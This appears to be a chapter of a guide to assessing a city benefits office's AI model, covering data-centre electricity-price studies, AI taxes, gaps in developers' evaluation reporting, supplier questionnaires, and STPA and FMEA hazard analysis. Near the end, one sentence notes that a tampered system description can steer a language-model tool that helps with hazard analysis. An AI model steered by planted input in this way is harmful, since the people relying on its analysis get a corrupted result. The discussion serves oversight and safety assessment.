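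The direction of the effect fits the economics of fixed costs, but its size is doubtful. The highway plan predicts data-centre capacity only weakly, scoring 7.9 on the standard test when researchers usually want at least 10. The plan also never changes, so the analysis can adjust for lasting differences between regions but not between individual states. In simpler comparisons within states and regions, the effect is close to zero. Restricting the data to 2019–24 halves the main estimate, yet Watten and colleagues use the larger one when they say that data centres cut the average household's rates by 6% in those years.

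**Evidence of higher rates.** MIT researchers estimated that the arrival of data centres raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, based on utilities from 2010 to 2024, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The average increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, while customer-owned cooperatives had none. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by Rana, Kaps and Netessine on 385 data centres and 42 utilities. It found that additions between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh), about 4% of the total rise over the period, and industrial prices by $5.40. The increases came with centres that rent space to other businesses, while those owned by the largest technology companies had no discernible effect.

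*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) models the electricity system directly, simulating power stations hour by hour in 23 US regions. It estimates that by 2025 data centres had raised the wholesale prices that utilities pay for power by 6.9% nationally and by 15% in northern Virginia. An earlier version put the national effect at 3 to 5%, so the estimate is sensitive to modelling choices.

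*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models Texas in 2030, assuming developers complete all 371 announced data-centre projects. The projects would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts, on a grid where existing demand ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts. In the model, household costs in the peak season rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, with 1.12 cents from wholesale prices and 0.52 cents from network charges. The increase falls to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants beside the data centres, and rises to 1.87 cents if regulators leave data centres out when dividing up network costs.

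These results are for 2023 weather, and other years give 1.28 to 2.26 cents. The model's treatment of shortages matters even more. Under a rule closer to the one Texas uses, the wholesale part alone is 2.34 to 2.89 cents in the other four years studied. Zhou and colleagues do not present the figures as forecasts of actual bills.

| Study | Period and place | Effect on a household using 1,000 kWh a month |
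|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2019–24 | About $11 less |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine, as Nordqvist reports | 42 utilities, 2020–25 | $1.70 more |
| MIT working paper, as EconoTimes reports | US utilities, 2010–24 | About $4 more |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas in 2030, if all announced projects go ahead | About $16 more in the peak season |

The first and third rows are rough estimates because they apply each study's percentage to the July 2026 national average price of 18.31 cents per kWh.

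### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different prices. A rise in the wholesale price raises the whole bill by a smaller percentage, and savings on fixed costs can offset that increase. Wholesale models such as that of Kay and colleagues leave out these savings, which are central to Watten and colleagues' argument.

The choice of comparison matters too. Kay and colleagues find that trade in electricity spreads price increases to regions with few data centres. If Virginia's data centres also raise prices in a neighbouring state, comparing the two states will miss the part of the increase that they share. Watten and colleagues checked for such spillovers, but their highway measure predicts data centres in neighbouring states so poorly that the check is almost uninformative. They also acknowledge that their method excludes national effects, such as higher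 natural gas prices, though they expect these to have been small.

The clearest evidence of cost shifting comes from PJM, which runs the grid in a region that includes New Jersey and northern Illinois. PJM holds auctions to secure generating capacity for future years. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), an article for an Illinois consumer group, reports that the auction price rose from about $29 to $329 per megawatt-day between the 2024–25 and 2026–27 delivery years. Utility Dive reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from four recent auctions to data centres. It also reports that data centres not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to the industry in the December 2025 auction.

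Most of this came after 2024, the last year in Watten and colleagues' data. They warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. According to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates. Does it matter?*, US residential electricity rates roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose by 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. The same article describes a Google-supported report that blames the structure of the power system more than growth in demand alone.

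The dispute continues even inside PJM, where *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers "mostly not yet". Overall, the evidence suggests that the average national effect was small until 2024, though it is unsettled whether it was an increase or a decrease, and that costs have since risen sharply where supply is short. It would help the benefits office to know which grid serves the vendor's data centre and what the operator has agreed to pay. In Ohio, regulators require large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from the outcome in the invented example, where the utility's costs rose to 10.5 cents.

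### Subsidies and payment for training data

A tax exemption for a data centre is a payment by other taxpayers, so the ledger should include it even though no money appears to change hands. The amount matters less than whether the operator would have built there without the exemption. If it would have, the exemption is just a transfer from the public to the operator; otherwise, the assessor can set the jobs and tax revenue that the centre brings against it. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their data-centre incentives or attach conditions to them.

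Training text is harder to value. Faivre and Cen note that Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and that many people whose work is used to train such models neither consented nor received payment. If a developer divided a $1 billion fund equally among those tokens, the author of a 100,000-word book, which has about 130,000 tokens, would receive about $9. A negotiated licence might pay more, but probably to a publisher with a large catalogue.

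Faivre and Cen see the same problem in tax credits. A credit based on the total a company pays creators encourages a few large deals, while one based on the number of creators paid encourages many small payments. The assessor can record in the office's ledger whether the model developer pays for text, and on what basis, without claiming to know the right price.

### Taxing the external costs

If a data centre harms others without compensating them, a government could tax it. Under Pigou's remedy, the tax equals the harm done by one more unit of activity, which gives the operator a reason to take that harm into account. Faivre and Cen consider how this might work for AI. They argue that taxes can also fund regulators and compensate people who lose out, using existing collection and audit systems.

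One paper compares three taxes a government could use to address the burdens of data centres. A tax on tokens would cover the use of AI models but not their training. A tax on purchases of computing time would cover training, but companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. A tax on electricity and water would cover both use and training, including in companies' own data centres, and would rely on figures that utilities already collect. However, the data-centre operator would pay this tax first and might not pass the cost on to AI companies and their customers.

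Measurement is the main difficulty. These are some of the problems that Faivre and Cen list:

- Data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and separating the two is hard.
- The harm from a unit of electricity, like that from a litre of water, depends on where the data centre is.
- Nobody can easily tell whether AI replaced a worker or helped one to do more.
- Misinformation spreads too widely for anyone to trace its costs to particular outputs.
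- Discrimination is hard to see in an individual case, and the loss of privacy may do no visible harm for years.
- Estimates of catastrophic risk are speculative.

The right tax on data centres' electricity use, if it were meant only to correct for their effect on other people's bills, would depend on how much each additional unit they use adds to those bills. This should be one of the easier effects to tax because electricity use is metered, but studies disagree on whether additional use raises other people's bills at all. If Watten and colleagues are right that it lowered them in the past, the correct tax would have been negative, meaning a subsidy.

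A tax on consumption would also have missed nearly all the costs that the monitor attributed to data centres in PJM's December 2025 auction, because those costs came from data centres that did not exist and so used no electricity. Faivre and Cen also mention a charge on reserved capacity, which would fit that problem better. Charging data centres for their own grid upgrades would not be enough either, because network costs make up only about a third of the increase in household costs in the Texas model.

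Company promises face the same difficulty. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic, an AI developer, says it will cover increases in consumer prices that its data centres cause. Someone has to calculate those increases, and the result could depend heavily on which of these methods they choose.

Some harms should not have a price. Faivre and Cen argue that taxing privacy violations or discrimination could suggest that a certain amount is acceptable for anyone who pays. If the benefits office were charged a fee for each false fraud accusation, it might decide that the accusations were worth the money. The family needs its rent payment back and a way to appeal.

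Faivre and Cen conclude that AI taxes deserve serious attention when they target specific harms. Their case is stronger for raising money than for correcting behaviour precisely, because a government can tax electricity at a modest rate without knowing the exact damage. Still, the revenue helps the people harmed only if the law directs it to them, and companies may move their computing elsewhere. The benefits office cannot levy taxes, but it can ask a vendor to pay for the charity's hours, a cost much easier to measure than the damage.

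### What a single total hides

The invented arrangement creates $10,000 of value a month, so reporting only the total would make it look like a success, even though the charity would be $12,000 worse off. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here they could, since the office and vendor gain $22,000 between them, but nobody has arranged for them to do so.

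The same problem occurs on a larger scale with electricity prices. Kay and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the extra money going to power generators is a transfer to plants that could already produce electricity for less than the market price. This transfer cancels out in a national total, but households still pay for it through their bills, and they may struggle to afford it. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports on a study in which lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the burden.

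Averages within a group can mislead in the same way. If the assistant saves 990 claimants ten minutes each but mistakenly stops ten others' rent money, claimants as a group gain about 165 hours, but the time saved does not replace the ten families' rent money. The assessor should report gains and losses separately for each group, show the worst individual outcomes beside the averages, and give a net total only after both.

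## Finding out what has already been measured and reported

The map of the benefits assistant lists the evidence for several links as either "none" or the vendor's word. Before the office pays for new tests, the assessor should look for what others have published about the model, the product and the suppliers. For each item, the assessor should record who produced it, when, how, and which version of the model they tested.

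The assessor then works out who could fill each remaining gap. Anyone with access to the chat window can ask about rent support in two languages and compare the answers. Only the model developer and its contractors know how many people labelled the training data, and only the office can find out whether its claimants miss deadlines. Evidence that a developer publishes about its own model is called first-party evidence, and evidence that outsiders produce is called third-party evidence.

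### What developers and outsiders report

The broadest count of both kinds is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 sources published afterwards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested rivals' models alongside their own.

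The researchers checked each source against Solaiman and colleagues' seven categories and scored the detail from 0 to 3:

- 0: no evaluation reported;
- 1: a vague mention, such as "we check for bias";
- 2: a concrete result, with too little about the method;
- 3: enough detail to understand the test properly or repeat it.

A report also scored 1 for environmental and financial costs if it gave technical details, such as the type of chip, that a reader could use to estimate those costs.

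| Category | Release reports that cover it, of 186 | Outsiders' results | Who can produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 93 | 1,388 | Anyone who can use the model |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 465 | Anyone who can use the model |
| Unequal performance | 65 | 386 | Anyone who can use the model |
| Financial costs | 86 | 164 | The developer; outsiders can estimate |
| Privacy | 32 | 162 | Outsiders can test for leaks; the developer knows what data it used |
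| Environmental costs | 77 | 154 | The developer and data-centre operator; outsiders can estimate |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 | 0 | The developer and its contractors; workers can describe their own conditions |

First-party reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party ones 2.64. These averages exaggerate the difference, because a release report scored zero for every category it omitted, while a third-party study counted only in the categories it covered. Reuel and colleagues also searched mostly peer-reviewed papers for third-party studies, and such papers have to explain their methods. The 0.77 appears to include reports that developers issued later, since the release reports alone average about 0.56. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, so third parties still explain their tests better, but more than half of the gap comes from categories that developers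 left out.

The scale rates how detailed the write-up is, not whether the test is valid. A bias test that covers only men and women could score 3 for a clear write-up and still give the office no information about claimants with disabilities. Somebody still has to judge the test, and a high score means the assessor has enough information to do so.

Labour is the largest gap in the reporting. Only 8.06% of the release reports mentioned the people who label data or moderate content, and no outsider in the sample supplied the missing information.

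Reuel and colleagues found that environmental reporting declined significantly after the third quarter of 2023. The average quarterly score, weighted by the number of models, fell from about 1.1 up to that point to 0.5 afterwards. The average was 1.7 for 2022, though from only 17 models, and 0.2 for the first nine months of 2025. Part of the decline may reflect a changing mix of developers, but the researchers also found that individual companies reported less over time.

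They interviewed ten people about the reasons, seven at organisations that build or evaluate models and three in universities or civil society. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said firms report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said the company played down bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass the company.

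Other reasons for not reporting were more innocent. Interviewees described a shortage of staff and of accepted methods, and some providers of computing power refuse to give even the zip code of a data centre. Ten interviews are enough to show that the reasons vary, but not how common each one is.

Some information comes out long after a model's release. OpenAI's first fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, appeared a year and a half later. The assessor should therefore repeat the search before the contract comes up for renewal.

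### What existing tests examine

Earlier surveys counted evaluations. Weidinger and colleagues gathered the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, and sorted them into capability, human interaction and systemic impact layers. Most were in the capability layer, few were in the other two, and 75% examined only text. Of the 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% covered links between gender and occupation.

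*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to 15 December 2023 and found more than 200 evaluations. The pattern was much the same, with 95 on representation and toxic content and very few on human autonomy, malicious use or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Four evaluations covered audio and none covered video. Largely the same team at Google DeepMind produced both surveys, so their agreement only weakly confirms the pattern. Both surveys are now out of date as guides to which tests exist.

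A separate search supports the main finding. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers on AI ethics, including papers on non-generative systems. Despite its 2025 publication date, the survey includes only papers collected by February 2024. They linked each measure to the part of the system it examines, and then to a hazard and a harm.

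In the benefits office, for example, the part could be the fraud ranking's output, and the measure could compare how often the ranking flags different groups. The hazard would be that one group faces far more checks, and the harm would be that honest families lose rent money.

| Part of the system | Share of the 791 measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
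| Data and other inputs | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures cover several parts. A quarter of the measures cover user interaction, whereas the Google DeepMind surveys found such measures scarce. However, many of them concern trust, often as reported by users, and a claimant can trust the assistant completely and still miss a deadline because of it.

Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Even a familiar criterion can mislead. Under one common rule, a disadvantaged group should receive a good outcome at least 80% as often as the most advantaged group. Suppose the ranking clears 90% of one group's claims without a check and 75% of another's. The ranking passes because 75 is 83% of 90, yet the second group faces checks on 25% of its claims, two and a half times the first group's 10%.

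Rismani and colleagues also found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. According to all three surveys, tests concentrate on the model and its outputs. The office can therefore expect to reuse some published results about wrong or offensive answers, but it will probably have to study missed deadlines and stopped payments itself.

### Disclosure at both ends of the supply chain

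*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The indicators include the resources that go into a model ("upstream") and its use and effects ("downstream"). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, usage and impact. They were more willing to publish test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a buyer cannot tell whether the model was trained on the answers.

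The scores behind the 18-point fall are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, explains that the researchers added indicators, made several existing ones harder to meet, scored new companies, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that had not prepared reports. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, including energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kWh. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, though it still ranked among the top scorers.

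Asking companies for information can lead them to publish more. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A city office has less influence than a public ranking, but it has some before it signs a contract, because the vendor wants its business.

Both the index and the count of release reports stop in 2025. Free Systems' *Model Cards* offers a quick look at newer models by turning AI companies' documentation into trading cards, which readers can use to compare models and find gaps in reporting. The assessor should still read the original document for the exact version the office would buy.

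### What a missing report means

When hardly any companies publish their results, a company's silence is little help in judging whether it is good or bad. The employee who said that firms avoid looking bad gives some support to the inference that silent companies have bad results, since a company with good results would have reason to publish them.

The labour figures show how little an omission reveals about how a developer treats its data workers. Of the 186 release reports, 171 did not mention these workers. Suppose that half of all the reports, 93, came from developers that treated them badly, and that none of the 93 mentioned them. The other 78 reports that left them out would then have come from developers that treated them well. A report that left them out would have a 54% chance of coming from a developer that treated them badly, compared with 50% for a report chosen at random. If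 some of the developers that treated them badly did mention them, an omission would be even weaker evidence of bad treatment.

A missing report is not evidence of safety either. Finding no sign of harm is reassuring only if somebody looked in a way that would probably have revealed it. Rauh and colleagues point out that the lack of tests for bias in generated speech did not mean experts thought such bias unlikely, since speech-recognition software was already known to work worse for some dialects. The benefits office could make the same mistake if it treats an empty complaints log as evidence that its assistant is safe. The log may be empty only because nobody has asked claimants about the assistant's answers, and those who never learn that it misled them won't complain.

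A vendor's refusal to answer a direct question can be more informative, particularly if its competitors answer it. The refusal still doesn't establish harm, because the vendor may be bound by a confidentiality agreement or may not have the figures.

### What to ask the supplier

The office should send every bidder the same questions and ask each to pass on those that only the model developer or data-centre operator can answer.

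| What to request | Who probably has it | What to do if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version behind the chat and the ranking, and notice before it changes | Vendor | Do not rely on published test scores |
| Test results, with the method, date, tester, languages covered and any overlap with training data | Developer and vendor | Run a smaller test on typical claimants' questions |
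| How often the fraud ranking wrongly flags honest claims, by group | Vendor, from trials or other customers | Run it on old claims whose outcomes the office knows |
| Main sources of training data, and whether claimants' messages will become training data | Developer and vendor | Forbid the use of claimants' messages in the contract |
| The number of data workers, their countries, tasks and pay, and the contractors that employ them | Developer and labelling contractors | Look for workers' accounts and independent studies |
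| Energy and water used per prompt, with the method, and the location of the data centres | Developer and data-centre operator | Estimate a range from published figures for similar models |
| Complaints, known failures and effects found at other customers | Vendor | Ask those customers directly |
| A list of harms that the supplier has not tested for | Developer and vendor | Treat every harm without a test result as untested |

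The last request is unusual but useful. Reuel and colleagues would have recorded any report that openly said an evaluation had not been done, but they found none. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether the developer never ran a test or ran it and didn't publish the result.

For the same reason, a blank cell is a poor record of an unanswered question. The assessor should choose one of these entries:

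- **Supplied:** the supplier gave the information, and the file contains a copy.
- **Does not apply:** the supplier explained why. For the 2024 index, several companies said that they had used no human labour to create training data.
- **Not measured:** the supplier says that nobody has the information.
- **Withheld:** the information exists, but the supplier will not share it.
- **Not known to the vendor:** the vendor asked its own supplier and got no answer.
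- **No reply:** the deadline passed.

The record should also include the wording of the question, the dates, the reason given and what the office did next. An entry might read: "3 March: asked how many people labelled the training data, and in which countries. 17 March: vendor replied that the developer treats this as confidential. Withheld; harm to data workers remains unknown. 20 March: asked the developer directly. Will ask again at renewal." This lets a later reader see that the office tried, and makes it harder for the vendor to claim that nobody asked.

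When the missing information is a quantity, such as electricity per prompt, the assessor should report the whole estimated range. To compare bids, the office can use the high end for any vendor that withheld its figure, and tell all bidders this in advance. Using the high end does not mean that the vendor's service uses more electricity, but it gives a vendor with a lower figure a reason to disclose it.

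## Finding hazards that component tests miss

The benefits office can learn a fair amount about the model from published tests, but little about what happens when a busy caseworker receives a long list of fraud flags. The office has to work that out for itself, preferably before launch. One way to do this is STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for control actions that could be unsafe and asks why each might happen. The analyst then turns the answers into constraints, which are rules about what people and software must or must not do.

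### Losses and hazards

The assessor already has a long list of losses from setting the boundary. These four are enough for a first pass:

- **L1:** a household goes without money it is entitled to;
- **L2:** an honest claimant faces an accusation of fraud;
- **L3:** the city pays people who are not entitled;
- **L4:** the advice charity loses hours to the office's mistakes.

The hazards are states of the service that could lead to these losses:

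- **H1:** the office withholds payment from an entitled claimant (L1, L2);
- **H2:** the service leaves a claimant with a false belief about a deadline or an entitlement (L1, L4);
- **H3:** the office pays a fraudulent claim (L3).

Beginners often list causes instead of hazards. Under the *STPA Handbook*'s rules, "the model makes things up" is not a hazard, because it refers to one component. An analyst who starts there may overlook other ways to misinform a claimant, such as a correct answer in language the claimant can't follow. "The office checks claims for fraud" isn't a hazard either, because the office has to do it. The handbook makes the same point about flying, which an aircraft must do to be useful even though it makes a crash possible. It suggests listing no more than seven to ten hazards.

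Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the office must not withhold payment from an entitled claimant. A second constraint is that if the office does withhold payment, it must detect the mistake and restore the money before the household misses its rent. Neither constraint specifies a solution, because choosing one this early could rule out better ones.

### Who controls what

The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. Control is used broadly here, so it includes a manager setting a target. Every controller, whether a person or software, has a way of making decisions and a process model, which is its set of assumptions about what it controls.

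| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it gets | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City leaders | Office managers | Budgets and savings targets | Monthly totals of claims closed and fraud found | The number of wrongful suspensions |
| Managers | Caseworkers | Caseloads and instructions | Files closed per week | Whether anybody read the files |
| Caseworkers | Payments | Pay, suspend or ask for documents | The file and its fraud rank | Results of appeals, which go to another department |
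| Vendor | Chat assistant and fraud ranking | Thresholds, filters and updates | Usage logs and fault reports | What the fraud checks found |

Drawing the structure can reveal problems before any further analysis, as the last column shows. The handbook's example of missing feedback comes from the University of Graz, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and for longer. The best remedy was to change the software rather than the pedals or the pilots. Caseworkers who never hear about successful appeals similarly get no signal that they should be less strict.

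The data centre's neighbours are missing from the diagram because it covers only what somebody controls. The analyst can partly fix this by adding the city's purchasing team and treating signing a contract without asking about noise as an unsafe action. Harms that nobody controls have to stay on the wider list drawn up when the boundary was set.

### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The analyst checks each of them for every command in the diagram, including a caseworker's power to suspend a payment.

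| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | A caseworker lets payments continue when the file contains clear evidence of fraud (H3) |
| Somebody takes it in the wrong circumstances | A caseworker accepts a fraud flag, which suspends payment, without reading the file when the backlog is high (H1) |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A caseworker suspends payment before the claimant's deadline for sending documents (H1) |
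| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A suspension continues after the claimant has proved entitlement (H1) |

The same checks apply to the chat assistant's answers. The assistant might leave out a deadline, give last year's, or mention a required document only after the claimant has sent the form.

A complete entry includes the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because accepting a flag is a normal part of a caseworker's job and is unsafe only in some conditions. The handbook says that the four types are provably complete, but the analysis can still be incomplete because the analyst has to think of the contexts.

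The unsafe action stays on the list even if the office objects that wrongly suspended claimants can appeal. Analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which a claimant doesn't know about appeals or the appeal takes two months.

### Causes and constraints

The analyst next asks why a caseworker might accept a flag without reading the file, and looks for the answer in the caseworker's beliefs, instructions and feedback. "Carelessness" would be a poor explanation because it gives the office little to change.

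| Possible cause | Constraint | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker thinks the ranking is nearly always right, having never heard of a successful appeal | Caseworkers must receive the results of appeals against their decisions | Appeals department |
| The caseworker reads a score of 87 as an 87% chance of fraud, when it means that the claim ranks above 87% of others | The screen must explain the score | Vendor |
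| The weekly target counts a suspension as a closed file | A suspension must not count towards the target until the caseworker has recorded the evidence for it | Managers |
| The ranking flags more claims than caseworkers have time to read | The number of flags must not exceed the number of files that staff can read | Vendor and managers |

Suppose the ranking flags 600 claims a month and each file takes half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 300 hours, but the caseworkers have only 200 hours, so 200 files go unread. If half of the flags are on honest claims, about 100 honest claimants a month could lose their payments without anyone reading their files. The ranking's accuracy score would be the same whether the caseworkers had 200 hours or 300, so a test of the ranking alone could not reveal the problem.

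Harm can also occur when everyone makes the right decision. If a caseworker lifts a suspension on Monday but the payment software runs only on Fridays, the money arrives too late for rent due on Wednesday. The constraint is that the office must be able to pay on the same day it lifts a wrongful suspension.

The analyst records the links from each constraint back to a cause, an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss. If somebody later proposes ending same-day payments to save money, the office can look up what those payments were meant to prevent. The assessor can also use these links to argue that the service is safe enough.

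### Scoring failures part by part

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s. The analyst lists the functions of a component or the steps of a process, then asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a Risk Priority Number. Failures with the highest numbers get attention first.

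One failure of the fraud ranking would be placing an honest claim near the top. Multiplying scores of 8 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 6 for difficulty of detection would give it a number of 240. The result looks more precise than it is. A rare mistake that causes a family to lose its home could score 160 (10 × 2 × 8), the same as a frequent delay in loading a page (2 × 8 × 10).

FMEA also starts from failures, so it can miss accidents in which nothing fails. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected the signals but left them out of the software's requirements. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, associate STPA with behaviour that is "unsafe but not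 unreliable" and FMEA with the reverse.

The contrast is less sharp for human work. An FMEA of the office's procedures could list "caseworker reads the file" as a step, "does not read it" as a failure, and perhaps the backlog as the cause. But the method does not require the analyst to ask who set the target or what the vendor knows about staffing.

STPA gives no probabilities, which is a drawback for an office that cannot afford every safeguard. The handbook argues that probabilities suit random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. It also describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one venting incident in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

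This is a good reason to distrust a calculated probability, but frequencies that the office can observe are still useful. Its software could log how often caseworkers accept a flag without opening the file, and that rate should affect what the office fixes first. The office can use STPA to decide what to count. Where it can't count, it can rank hazards by the severity of the losses they lead to, as the handbook allows.

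### Both methods applied to image generators

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image software. They held workshops with 15 artists who used such software and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated it. They then studied three scopes: the preparation of the training data, the combination of the image model with prompt and image filters, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product to plan a video. The lead author spent 10–12 hours applying each method to each scope, or 60–72 hours in all.

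With FMEA, the researchers listed 22 possible failures in preparing the data, 14 in combining the models and 11 in the filmmaker's use. With STPA, they listed 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions for the same three stages. Both totals are 47, but they don't show that the methods are equally good, because neither list was meant to be complete and the two count different things.

Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words, including words used mainly by particular social groups. The software might then be unable to draw what artists from those groups asked for. The FMEA also listed a prompt filter that failed on Arabic typed in Latin letters. A benefits office with multilingual claimants could easily have a similar problem.

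Using STPA, the researchers also found problems between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical requirements sent them too late for the product team to build the filters. In another, the product team adjusted the image model without seeing the results from the picture filter. Testing the model would not reveal either problem. The researchers found all of this without detailed knowledge of the model, which is encouraging for a city office whose vendor discloses little.

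The study gives only modest support to the broader claims for STPA. The *STPA Handbook* says that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and more, at much lower cost. People who developed or teach the method wrote the handbook, so they are not neutral judges. In the image study, the two methods took about the same time. The same person led both sets of analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. All the researchers had less than ten years' experience in safety engineering.

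Finding more hazards does not necessarily reduce harm, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with the existing literature but did not follow a product to see whether acting on the findings protected anyone. They note that validation is difficult because the analysis predicts failures that have not happened.

The handbook reports a more demanding test, in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident. In some of these cases, only STPA identified the cause. The city could try this on a small scale by giving an analyst the original plans for an old service that went wrong, without saying what happened. If the analysis missed the problem, the office would have reason to be less confident in its analysis of the assistant.

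### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, developed a version of STPA for AI called PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They based it on three cases:

- **Sepsis warning:** a Dutch hospital was developing a model to predict a dangerous infection in premature babies before doctors suspected it. Doctors would make the final decision.
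- **Insulin dosing:** Canadian researchers were developing software that would learn how much insulin each diabetic patient needed and set the dose without human approval.
- **Image generation:** this case used the interviews and workshops with developers and artists.

The researchers kept STPA's four steps but interpreted some of them differently. They expanded the list of losses beyond death, injury and damage to include poor performance and social harms, such as loss of privacy or creativity. People disagree much more about these harms than about plane crashes. Writing the list first lets others see what the analyst left out, though it does not settle the disagreement.

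The researchers also drew boundaries around the work of preparing data, building the model and using it, rather than around the model alone. Developers can choose the data and set a filter's threshold, but they have limited control over what a model learns. These boundaries still leave gaps, since the image case covered how developers processed existing data but not how people had collected it. An assessor concerned about data workers would have to add the collection stage.

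The most useful change for the benefits office concerns who is in control. The sepsis alarm is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the software controls the doctors, and the diagram has to change even though the model is the same. The fraud ranking could change roles just as easily. If managers told caseworkers to justify in writing every flag they reject, but not the ones they accept, the ranking would determine many of the decisions even if it were still called advice.

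PHASE also adds a type of cause that traditional STPA does not usually cover, in which the system gains new abilities or uses faster than people update the safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most advanced AI systems, proposes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always be adequate for the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If an update lets the benefits assistant submit forms as well as explain them, the office needs to repeat its analysis before switching the feature on.

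Analysts using PHASE found hazards that accuracy tests could miss. In the sepsis case, they saw that the training data might include information that existed only because doctors already suspected an infection. A model could use it to score well on past cases, yet give no early warning in practice. They also saw that frequent false alarms could lead doctors to ignore a real one. In the insulin case, the diagram showed that the patient had no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the dosing software. Both relied on a glucose sensor, so a faulty reading could lead to a wrong dose.

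Rismani and colleagues report four benefits: seeing hazards across the whole system, accounting for social causes, tracing a harm to those who could prevent it, and tracking changes over time. These are their own reflections on three cases, supported by a pilot with students, not results from a controlled comparison.

They also acknowledge that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and that a careless analyst can leave out social factors. To address this, they recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers another remedy, a formal structure for writing scenarios that is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps.

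Comparing lists can also give a rough estimate of how many unsafe actions are missing from both. Suppose a caseworker and a charity adviser, working separately, each list 20 unsafe actions and have 10 in common. Together they have found 30. The caseworker found half of the adviser's list. If the caseworker also found about half of all unsafe actions, the total is about 40, and about 10 are still missing. The true total is probably higher, because both people tend to notice the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones.

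Several analysts cost more than one, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. The paper applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to help with STPA itself. It identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. An office could use a language model to suggest unsafe actions, but someone who knows the work should check the suggestions and look for others.

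### Effects that build up across suppliers

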